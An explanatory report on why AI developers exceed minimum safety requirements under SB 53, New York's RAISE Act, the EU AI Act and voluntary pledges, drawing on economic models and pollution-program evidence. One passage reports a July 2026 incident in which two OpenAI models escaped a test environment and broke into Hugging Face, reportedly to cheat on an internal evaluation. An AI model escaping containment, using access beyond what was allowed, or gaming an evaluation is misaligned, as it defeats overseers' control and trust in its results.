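# When AI developers exceed minimum safety requirements for reputational reasons

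## What counts as doing more than the rules require?

Safety requirements for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) come from statutes, pledges the companies signed, and policies they wrote themselves. A developer over-complies when it measurably exceeds one of these requirements. Reputation is one of many possible reasons to do so, since customers, staff, investors and officials may treat a developer better if they think it is careful.

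OpenAI's own publications distinguish between what the law requires and what the company does beyond that. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". To check such a claim, an outsider has to know which requirements the company means, what they demand, and what the company actually does.

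Until recently, few laws set safety requirements that AI developers could exceed. Both OpenAI documents are frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

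### Three minimums

Whether an AI developer has done more than required depends on which requirement is meant. There are up to three: the minimum set by a given law, by a pledge the developer signed, and by its own published policy. These minimums can differ widely, and they change over time. In early 2024, for example, a developer that published a safety framework exceeded the law, because neither California nor the European Union required one. A year later, many of the same companies were obliged to publish one under a pledge they had signed in Seoul. Since January 2026, a statute has required large developers in California to publish one.

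Over-compliance also has to be judged separately for each requirement. If the law allows fifteen days for an incident report and a developer files in two, it has over-complied on speed. If the report omits half of the required contents, the developer has breached the content requirement, and filing early does not make up for that.

The main instruments stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main demands | Start | Penalty |
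|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file with the state | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
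| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above 10²³ operations that can generate language; heavier duties from 10²⁵ | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; in the heavier tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
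| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Detailed measures for meeting the Act's duties | July 2025 | None of its own |
| White House commitments | Seven companies at first, others later | Eight promises, among them testing, security and public reporting | July 2023 | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; hold back a model whose risks stay above them | May 2024 | None |

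### The laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law has two tiers, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters like its intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

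A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, must also write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models, and manages risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year. Its reports on new models must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

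SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and mitigations, but lets the developer choose them and sets no required level of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as the law's design, in which California trusts companies to devise their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government the means to verify what they report. A developer can easily exceed a minimum that consists mostly of having a document and following it, so the claim that a practice goes "beyond the law" carries little information by itself. The statute also names some steps above the minimum. A developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match or beat industry best practice in its disclosures, and likewise to report critical incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

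It is also uncertain how many developers have crossed that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found only three models above 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is probably an undercount, because developers seldom publish the figure and SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The uncertainty matters because publishing a framework goes beyond what SB 53 requires of a developer below the threshold but is mandatory for a large developer above it.

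New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final text, from the New York State Senate, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, with small differences that could matter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The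 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts once the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that one occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, at the large developers' expense.

A second New York bill, proposed in May, would have that office set minimum standards for what frameworks contain (New York State Senate, 2026). If it passed, New York would have a minimum standard for safety itself, and a developer's claim to exceed it would be much easier to test. CSIS notes that outside evaluation of models is optional in California and New York but compulsory under Illinois's S.B. 315. An outside audit can therefore exceed the legal requirements in California or New York but only meet them in Illinois.

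The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than the American laws do. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to those that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to CSIS, a model falls into this category if it reaches 10²⁵ operations or the EU's AI Office designates it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists more risks than the American laws do, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as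 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Separate duties to label AI-generated content began to apply on the same day as enforcement. The fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out, grow with the size of the company, so a large developer risks far larger fines under the EU's Act than under California's law.

### The pledges

The EU's Code of Practice is somewhere between a law and a pledge. The AI Act states companies' duties for the most powerful models in broad terms, and the Code spells out measures for meeting them. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. A company that doesn't sign must still comply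 with the Act in some other way.

The negotiators disagreed about whether a company that follows the Code does more than the Act requires. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that industry thought this went beyond the Act, while researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". If industry was right, a signatory that hires outside evaluators does more than the law requires but no more than it pledged. If the Code only makes explicit what the Act already implies, the signatory does no more than either requires. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise than the American ones: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious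 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The two older pledges have no statute behind them. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. They promised:

1. to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, that is, deliberately try to make them do harm in order to find weaknesses;
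2. to share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. to develop ways for users to tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society;
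8. to build AI that helps with major social problems.

Several of these commitments are hard to breach because they are hard to measure. For example, no one can say how much research amounts to "priority". The companies also meant the commitments to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. They are separate from the White House Accord of September 2026, a newer set of voluntary commitments.

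At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies made narrower but in one respect stronger commitments. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. If it could not keep a model's risk below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. CSIS counts the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules, and they are plainly light on enforcement and incident reporting. But California's SB 53 contains no general duty to hold back a dangerous model. A signatory could publish a careful account of a risk above its threshold, release the model under a framework that permits it, and comply with SB 53 while breaking its Seoul commitment.

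### When a developer's own policy becomes law

The third minimum is the one a developer sets for itself. Suppose a company announces in a blog post that two outside groups will each test every new model for a month before release, but then has only one group test its next model, for two weeks. SB 53 does not require outside testing, only a description of the company's approach to it and a summary of how far outsiders were involved. On testing, the company has therefore exceeded the law but broken its own promise, and press coverage could truthfully emphasize either.

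The result changes if the promise is in the company's official framework and the company is large enough for the law to apply. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates SB 53, and the RAISE Act will have the same rule. Testing for only two weeks would then break the law as well as the promise, although a company that had not promised outside testing could do none without breaking the law.

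An ambitious framework raises the legal minimum only for the company that wrote it, which gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer may also try to keep its more demanding practices in a separate document. It is unclear whether the law would still cover those practices, because the statute defines a framework broadly enough to include more or less any written protocol for managing catastrophic risk.

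### Conduct that resembles over-compliance

Early compliance can be mistaken for over-compliance. The RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, so a developer that adopts its 72-hour deadline in December 2026 is ahead of the law, but only for a few weeks. Conduct counts as over-compliance only if it will still exceed the rule once the rule applies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers of the most advanced models already had to meet their duties between August 2025 and August 2026, although the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. Meeting those duties when there was no fine for breaking them may indicate something about a provider's motives, but it is not over-compliance.

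A safety margin is harder to distinguish from extra effort made for its own sake or for reputation, because the developer does exceed the minimum. Suppose a company's training run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and the company may not know how much it will do, so it treats the model as covered from the start. Or suppose it sets an internal deadline of five days for reports due in fifteen, because investigations overrun. In both cases the company is guarding against accidental breach. If it could measure and predict perfectly, it would drop the margin but keep any practice it valued for its own sake or for its reputation. Outsiders can rarely test which it would do. Vague rules make the problem worse, because a developer that doesn't know exactly where the minimum lies has to aim above it.

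A developer that promises to exceed the law sets itself a new minimum, but it exceeds the law only when it acts on the promise. Developers can fall well short of their promises. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments in which only Anthropic scored as high as B–, and the other leading developers scored C or worse. Such grades depend on the grader's criteria, but they are reason enough to assess what developers sign separately from what they do. This is especially important when reputation is at stake, because a developer can get credit for a promise on the day it announces it and not have to do the promised work until later.

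### What makes a benefit reputational

A benefit is reputational if it depends on what other people believe about the developer. One way to identify such a benefit is to ask whether it would disappear if the developer did the same work in secret. If a company better secures the servers that hold its model weights, the weights become harder to steal whether or not anyone hears of the work, so that benefit is not reputational. If a bank then chooses the company's model because it has read about the security, the bank's business is a reputational benefit. Much safety work brings both kinds of benefit, so a reputational benefit does not prove that the developer acted to get it.

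People's beliefs about a developer's safety can be wrong. A developer can gain from presenting its conduct as safer than it is, which critics call safety-washing, or get no credit for careful work that nobody sees. SB 53 limits safety-washing somewhat by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

An episode from July 2026 contains most of these elements. Two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, reportedly in search of information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California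 did not consider the incident to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. By SB 53's standard, OpenAI's disclosure was therefore over-compliance. It may have earned the company some trust. It may also have limited a loss, because Hugging Face could have published the facts itself and silence would have looked worse. Either effect would be reputational because it would depend on what people believe about OpenAI.

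In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity. The request was not over-compliance, because asking for a rule does not change how a company behaves. It could still benefit OpenAI's reputation, since Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests it might help the company show regulators and investors that it favours safe development. Darren Kimura, the head of the AI control company AI Squared, said OpenAI might also gain because it can absorb the costs of stricter rules, while smaller competitors may not be able to. OpenAI would have that advantage even if nobody thought better of the company, so the benefit is commercial rather than reputational.

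## Why would a company pay for more safety than the law demands?

Safety work costs money and can delay a product, so a company that cares only about profit will exceed a legal minimum only if it gets something in return. Economists have identified several possible benefits, some unrelated to reputation, mostly while studying why factories pollute less than their permits allow. Their explanations differ in who has to notice the extra work and in how they predict companies will respond when buyers, laws or competitors change.

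### Competing for buyers who value safety

Some buyers will pay more for a better product. Arora and Gangopadhyay's *Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance* (1995) models two companies whose products differ in environmental quality. All buyers prefer the cleaner product, but some will pay more for it than others. If both companies stop at the legal minimum, buyers can choose only on price, and the companies undercut each other until neither makes much profit. If one company exceeds the minimum, it can charge more to the buyers who care most, while the other keeps the buyers who mainly want a low price. The extra quality is profitable partly because making the products less alike reduces price competition.

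The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that sells to banks or hospitals, which lose a lot if a model leaks data, provided these customers care about the risk and can tell which model is safer. A hospital has an obvious reason to pay for protecting patient records, but much less reason to pay for preventing a cyberattack on somebody else's power grid, because it would bear the extra price and get only a small part of the benefit. Competition for buyers therefore better explains extra work on risks to customers than extra work on catastrophic risks to the public.

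A company with this motive should do more where buyers ask for it and less elsewhere. According to Mark Sharfman's research in the Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001), DuPont put recycled material into its Tyvek plastic envelopes, whose buyers wanted it, but not into its Tyvek building materials, whose buyers didn't. The company should also want to stay ahead of its competitors, because if they all matched its quality, buyers would go back to choosing on price and it would lose its premium.

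### What outsiders can see

Buyers can reward only the safety they know about. A small example makes the consequences clear. Suppose a developer chooses a level of safety *s*, which costs it 2*s*², so that each additional unit costs more than the last. In return it earns 12*vs* in reputation, where *v* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well outsiders can see the safety. Its gain is

12*vs* − 2*s*².

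The developer should keep adding safety until the next small increase costs as much as it earns. An increase earns 12*v* per unit and costs 4*s* per unit, so the best level is *s* = 3*v*. Now suppose the law requires a level of at least 2.

| Visibility *v* | Level the developer prefers | Level it chooses under the law | Amount above the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
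| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With full visibility, the developer chooses a safety level of 3, one unit above the legal minimum of 2. Moving from 2 to 3 costs it 10 and earns it 12. With visibility of one third, it would prefer a level of 1 and chooses 2 only because the law requires it. Moving to 3 would still cost 10 but would earn only 4.

Concern for reputation leads developers to do safety work that outsiders can see. Suppose two kinds of safety work have the same costs and would earn the same credit if everyone could see them. One is testing with published results, for which *v* is 1, and the other is securing unreleased models against theft, for which *v* is 1/3. The developer will exceed the law on testing but do only what the law requires on security, even if security would prevent more harm. In this example, the law doubles the amount of security work but doesn't change the amount of testing.

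The formula leaves out the possibility that a developer can spend money to raise *v*, for example by letting outside experts inspect its work. A developer may also value safety for reasons that don't depend on visibility, in which case it would do some safety work even if *v* were zero. The formula also assumes that people's beliefs about a developer's safety depend at least slightly on how safe it really is. If a press release improved its reputation as much as safety work did, a developer that cared only about reputation would issue the press release instead of doing the work.

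### Heading off a law

A company may also want to impress campaigners and legislators, because acting voluntarily may persuade them that they don't need a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this pre-emption as a three-stage game. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the resulting law depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies make and sell their products, bearing the cost of both the voluntary cuts and any further cuts the law requires.

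Because political campaigns are expensive, companies can prevent a law by voluntarily doing less than it would require. Suppose consumers expect to win a law worth 10 to them, through a campaign that would cost them 3. They won't campaign if companies voluntarily do anything worth more than 7 to them. (In the full model, voluntary action also changes what a campaign could win.) The companies also avoid the cost of fighting the law. Under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, Maxwell and colleagues proved that consumers gain as well, since they would have campaigned if that had been better for them.

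If campaigning cost 12 in the same example, the campaigners would never start, and the companies would have no reason to do anything. If campaigning were very cheap, the companies would have to offer nearly everything the law would demand, and they may prefer to risk the political fight. Between these extremes, a greater threat of regulation brings more voluntary action. A company that is trying to pre-empt a law should therefore do more when a bill gains support and less when it fails, even if its customers' demands stay the same.

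Pre-emption also gives each company a reason to rely on the others' efforts. If four developers do enough to satisfy the legislature, a fifth benefits without doing anything. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies acting separately can still pre-empt a law if each knows its own contribution is decisive, but in fewer circumstances than companies that coordinate. Broad participation may also be more persuasive. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict environmental rules among voters, activists and officials, most strongly when every company in an industry took part.

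The argument depends on the model's assumption that companies can't easily reverse their voluntary cuts, as when a factory has built them into its machinery. A developer can weaken a published AI policy much more easily, and California's SB 53 allows it to. Campaigners who expect this have good reason to keep asking for a law.

### Influencing a law that is coming anyway

Sometimes a legislature has decided to regulate but hasn't settled the details. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, consider a regulator that is about to set a minimum quality standard for two companies, one with a better product than the other.

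The result depends on whether the regulator or the better company moves first. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, an earlier version of the paper, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) found that a minimum standard normally leads both companies to improve. Their products become more alike, so they compete harder on price. Industry profits fall, but society as a whole is better off. However, if the better company can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society is worse off. This is probably because the standard can then raise only the other company's quality, so the regulator achieves less by being strict.

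A company following this strategy would make a visible, hard-to-reverse commitment after a legislature decides to act but before a regulator sets the standard. New York would create this gap if it passed its pending bill to have a state office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The company would also want the minimum to be low, because a low minimum keeps its competitor's product inferior.

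A company that is good at safety might instead want the legal minimum to be high. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one dominant company and many small ones, in which the dominant company can raise everyone's costs. One example is a compulsory product standard, which might cost the dominant company almost nothing and drive some of its competitors out of the market. The strategy can work even if they all stay, because competitors produce less when their costs rise, so the dominant company can charge more or sell more straight away.

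The strategy is profitable if the dominant company can raise its price by more than its own average cost rises. Suppose a new testing rule adds $1 to a large developer's cost per customer and $4 to its smaller competitors' costs. If the market price rises by $2, the large developer makes an additional $1 on each customer it keeps. If price-sensitive buyers limit the increase to 50 cents, the developer makes 50 cents less on each customer and should oppose the rule. The developer therefore needs to be able to meet the rule at a lower cost than its competitors, and it needs customers who won't buy less when the price rises.

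None of this requires the developer's reputation to improve, but it doesn't yet explain over-compliance, because a developer that tests its own models more thoroughly raises only its own costs. Denicolò (2008) explains it with a model in which the government doesn't know how expensive a stricter rule would be. A company with low costs can exceed the current rule to show that going further is affordable, and the government may then require it of everyone. This is a costly signal, because a company with high costs would find it too expensive to imitate.

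When a regulator asks for comments, a company that wants to keep its lead will argue against making its own practice compulsory, while one that wants to raise its rivals' costs will argue for it. Which rivals a stricter rule would burden depends partly on its thresholds. If SB 53's framework duty became stricter but kept the same revenue threshold, it wouldn't burden a start-up, but it could still hurt another large developer with a less experienced safety team.

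### Sharing a good name

Outsiders often find it easier to recognise a label than to judge a company's work. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash therefore analyse voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members agree to do more than the law requires and in return can use the club's name. Each member can benefit from the name without reducing the benefit to the others, but companies outside the club get no credit.

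A club like this has to be well known enough for customers or officials to reward its members. It also has to catch members that don't do the work. Otherwise, they benefit from the club's reputation anyway, outsiders eventually learn that membership means little, and honest members have less reason to stay. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions two American examples: the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. The paper notes that people generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

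A member of a club gets credit for belonging, so it has little reason to do more than the club requires, and many members should end up at about the same level of safety. Members should also want one another to keep up, since a scandal at one company damages the name they all use, whereas a company that attracts buyers by being safer benefits when its competitors fall behind. The signatories of the Seoul commitments have something like a shared label, but no way to penalise a member that damages it.

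### Margins and by-products

A safety margin against accidental breach is useful to a company even if nobody notices it. Suppose a developer has 15 days to report an incident, and its filing dates follow a bell curve centered on the day it aims for, with a standard deviation of three days. It will be late half the time if it aims for day 15, but only about once in 44 reports if it aims for day 9. With the earlier target, it will usually file several days early.

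This margin should shrink when the penalty for lateness falls, whether or not outsiders ever learn the filing dates.

Over-compliance can also be a by-product of something else. Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz, in another paper in the Environmental Law Institute volume, looked at American factories and sewage plants that released far less of a common water pollutant than their permits allowed. Most of the plants were publicly owned utilities, so competition for customers couldn't explain it. Pressure from local residents or managers might. Equipment may also come only in certain sizes, leaving a plant to choose between breaking its limit and doing much better than it. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz thought the equipment explanation unlikely in most cases, because the plants had improved gradually. A plant may also be meeting a stricter rule on some other pollutant or preparing for a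 rule that hasn't taken effect.

Illinois requires outside evaluation of AI models and California doesn't, so a developer that operates in both states may exceed Californian law because it uses one testing process for both. Publishing the same results in California would cost it very little more. We could count this as evidence of concern for reputation only if we knew that the developer would have paid for the evaluation without the Illinois law.

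Weak enforcement reduces the need for a safety margin, but it doesn't remove every reason to exceed a rule. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) models a government that sets a quality standard it can't enforce effectively. A company can ignore, meet or exceed the standard, and politicians or interest groups may react after it releases its product. A large AI developer could easily afford a fine under SB 53, but a public campaign or a hostile inquiry might cost it much more.

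### Models made for AI

AI developers often sell to other companies, which deal with the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer whose customers compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency may lose reputation or pay a fine. Both the agency and the developer can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training. In the paper's basic version, accidents don't hurt the developer's reputation, but the developer can charge more for a safer model because the agencies will have fewer accidents.

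Each agency wants training to continue until a little more would cost as much as the accidents it prevents. The total amount it wants, counting the useful part of the developer's training, is

(*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *b* reflects the cost of avoidable accidents, *A* is how strongly the agency's profits respond to its costs, *λ* is the price of training, and *β* is how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. If *β* is 1 and *bA*/*λ* is 9, the agency wants a total of 3. A legal minimum of 2 changes nothing because the market already produces 3. A minimum of 4 produces more safety but lowers the agencies' profits, and a very strict minimum might lead them to stop using the model.

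Tsoy found that competition generally makes the agencies invest more than would maximize the industry's combined profits. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for the training while its customers keep part of the benefit. But adding competitors doesn't always increase safety, because lower profits leave each agency with less to gain from preventing accidents.

These results depend on accidents hurting the company that deploys the AI model. If travellers never found out that the advice was wrong, *b* would be lower. If *b* fell to a ninth of its value, the agency would want a total of 1 instead of 3, and would do 2 only because the law required it. The theoretical model also includes no race, so nobody gains by releasing a less safe product sooner. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training.

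Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argued that careful development takes longer and that the first company to release a new kind of system may gain a lasting advantage. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its competitors have a reason to do the same. They may all end up in the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. Even if the companies dislike this result, they may be unable to avoid it, because any company that slows down alone expects to lose.

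Askell and colleagues set out when a company should be careful anyway. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its competitor being careful. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. It should be careful if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, or lose less when only one of them is careful. It also helps if cutting corners is less profitable, whether one company does it or both do. Reputation can affect several of these payoffs. If customers can tell careful work from careless work, a company may lose less by being careful alone and gain less by cutting corners.

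The pessimistic part of the argument assumes that moving first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that were true of AI, companies would have much less reason to hurry. The hopeful part assumes that each company understands what the other is doing, which Askell and colleagues list as a simplification. If a competitor can't see that a developer has slowed down to test its model, the slowdown does nothing to build trust. Very rapid progress would also be a problem, because a careless company might gain a decisive lead before customers or courts could respond.

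*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar race in more mathematical detail. Two developers compete for a large prize, such as the profits from dominating a market. A careful developer pays for precautions and advances at a speed of 1. A reckless one skips them and advances at a higher speed *s*, but has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has won. If only one developer is reckless, it finishes first and takes the whole prize. If both are careful or both are reckless, they share it.

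When the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, the results depend on two comparisons. Two reckless developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones and keep the prize with probability 1 − *r*, so as a pair they are better off than the careful ones if *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. An individual developer also has to consider losing the race. If it is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful competitor and nothing against a reckless one. If it is reckless, it gets *s*(1 − *r*) times the whole prize against a careful competitor and *s*(1 − *r*) times half the prize against a reckless one. If it considers both kinds of competitor equally likely, it will do better by being reckless unless 3*s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1.

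If reckless work is one and a half times as fast as careful work, these conditions put the boundaries at disaster probabilities of about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers have enough reason to be careful without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to be reckless. Below 33%, Han and colleagues regard recklessness as desirable, because faster innovation is worth the risk. In that range, a rule that punished all unsafe work would do more harm than good.

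One proposed alternative is a voluntary pledge. Developers may promise each other to be careful, and any developer that breaks its promise faces punishment from the other developer or from an outside institution. The punishment slows the violator down. A developer that never promised can be reckless without being punished, but others can see that it hasn't promised and refuse to be careful when dealing with it.

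Han and colleagues then calculated which strategies would spread if developers copied the more successful ones. When the risk was low, most developers made no pledge and took risks openly. At moderate risk, the most common strategy was to make the pledge, keep it and punish anyone who broke it. At high risk, developers were mostly careful without making a pledge. The pledge therefore improved safety at moderate risk, where it was needed, without preventing risk-taking when the risk was low. But when punishing a violator slowed the punisher as much as the violator, some developers made the pledge and broke it. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation might be a more effective punishment.

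In this model, developers always find out when someone breaks a promise, and the result depends heavily on this. In one case, punishment reduces a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If others noticed only a quarter of the violations, the violator's average speed would be 1.25, still higher than a careful competitor's. The pledge would then mostly help violators, who could benefit from their partners' caution without slowing down themselves.

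The dilemma also depends on safety work taking time. If careful and reckless developers advanced at the same speed, they would share the prize. The reckless one would save only the cost of precautions while risking its whole share, which would not be worthwhile if the prize were large enough. Safety work that costs money but doesn't delay a release should therefore be much easier to sustain through voluntary promises than work that does.

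The claim that recklessness can be desirable deserves more scepticism. In the model, a reckless developer that causes a disaster loses its prize, but nobody else is harmed. If disasters also harmed the public, taking risks would be worthwhile in fewer cases, and perhaps in none. A pledge that let developers opt out would then leave some dangerous work unpunished, even if everyone who signed kept their word.

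*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) addresses detection more directly by adding journalists to the game. Developers choose whether to pay extra to make a safe product, and users choose whether to adopt it. The media investigate developers and tell users what they find, but users bear the cost of the investigation, directly or indirectly. In this game, a developer gains from safety only if enough users read accurate reports and act on them. If the reports are unreliable, or cost users more than they are worth, an unsafe developer can keep its customers and the money it saved on safety.

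## What happened when firms in other industries exceeded the minimum?

Most of the field evidence on over-compliance concerns pollution in the United States. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required factories to disclose their yearly releases of more than 320 toxic chemicals. Researchers can use these reports, the Toxics Release Inventory, to check what companies did after promising to do more than the law required. Companies have to report whether or not they join a voluntary programme, so the data also cover those that made no promise.

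### The selection problem

Comparing factories that joined a voluntary programme with factories that didn't doesn't by itself show whether the programme worked. Suppose members cut their emissions by 10% and non-members by 6%. The programme may have caused the four-point difference, or the members may have already been about to replace old equipment and joined to get credit for it, in which case the programme achieved nothing.

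Selection can also hide a real benefit. If companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, members that cut it by 10% might have managed only 3% on their own, and the programme would account for the other seven points. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that nobody can know in advance whether selection makes a programme look better or worse than it is. In the best-studied programmes, the members were mostly large companies and heavy polluters, although people often assume that cleaner companies join.

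### A pledge rewarded with publicity

In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to help cut releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies that joined this 33/50 Program didn't have to set a numerical target and could drop out without penalty. In return, the EPA named them in its reports and gave them certificates. About 1,300 companies joined (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*), and the EPA considered the 50% goal met a year early.

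*A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (Arora and Cason, Resources, 1994) found that large companies, large emitters and companies in industries that advertise heavily were more likely to join a voluntary EPA program. The link with advertising suggests that participants cared what consumers thought. Joining doesn't seem to have earned them leniency. Of 23 companies that the EPA fined under the main toxic substances law in 1993, eight were participants, and they received the highest fines.

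The timing of the reductions suggests that the programme had some effect. Between 1988 and 1990, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16%, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 24%. In the programme's first year, releases of the 17 fell by 21% and releases of the others by 8%. However, companies that hadn't joined also cut the 17 chemicals faster than before. Arora and Cason thought the programme had made safer substitutes easier for everyone to get. Another possibility is that all these companies were preparing for stricter federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. The programme's goals were also measured from 1988, so the 16% reduction made before the first invitation counted towards them.

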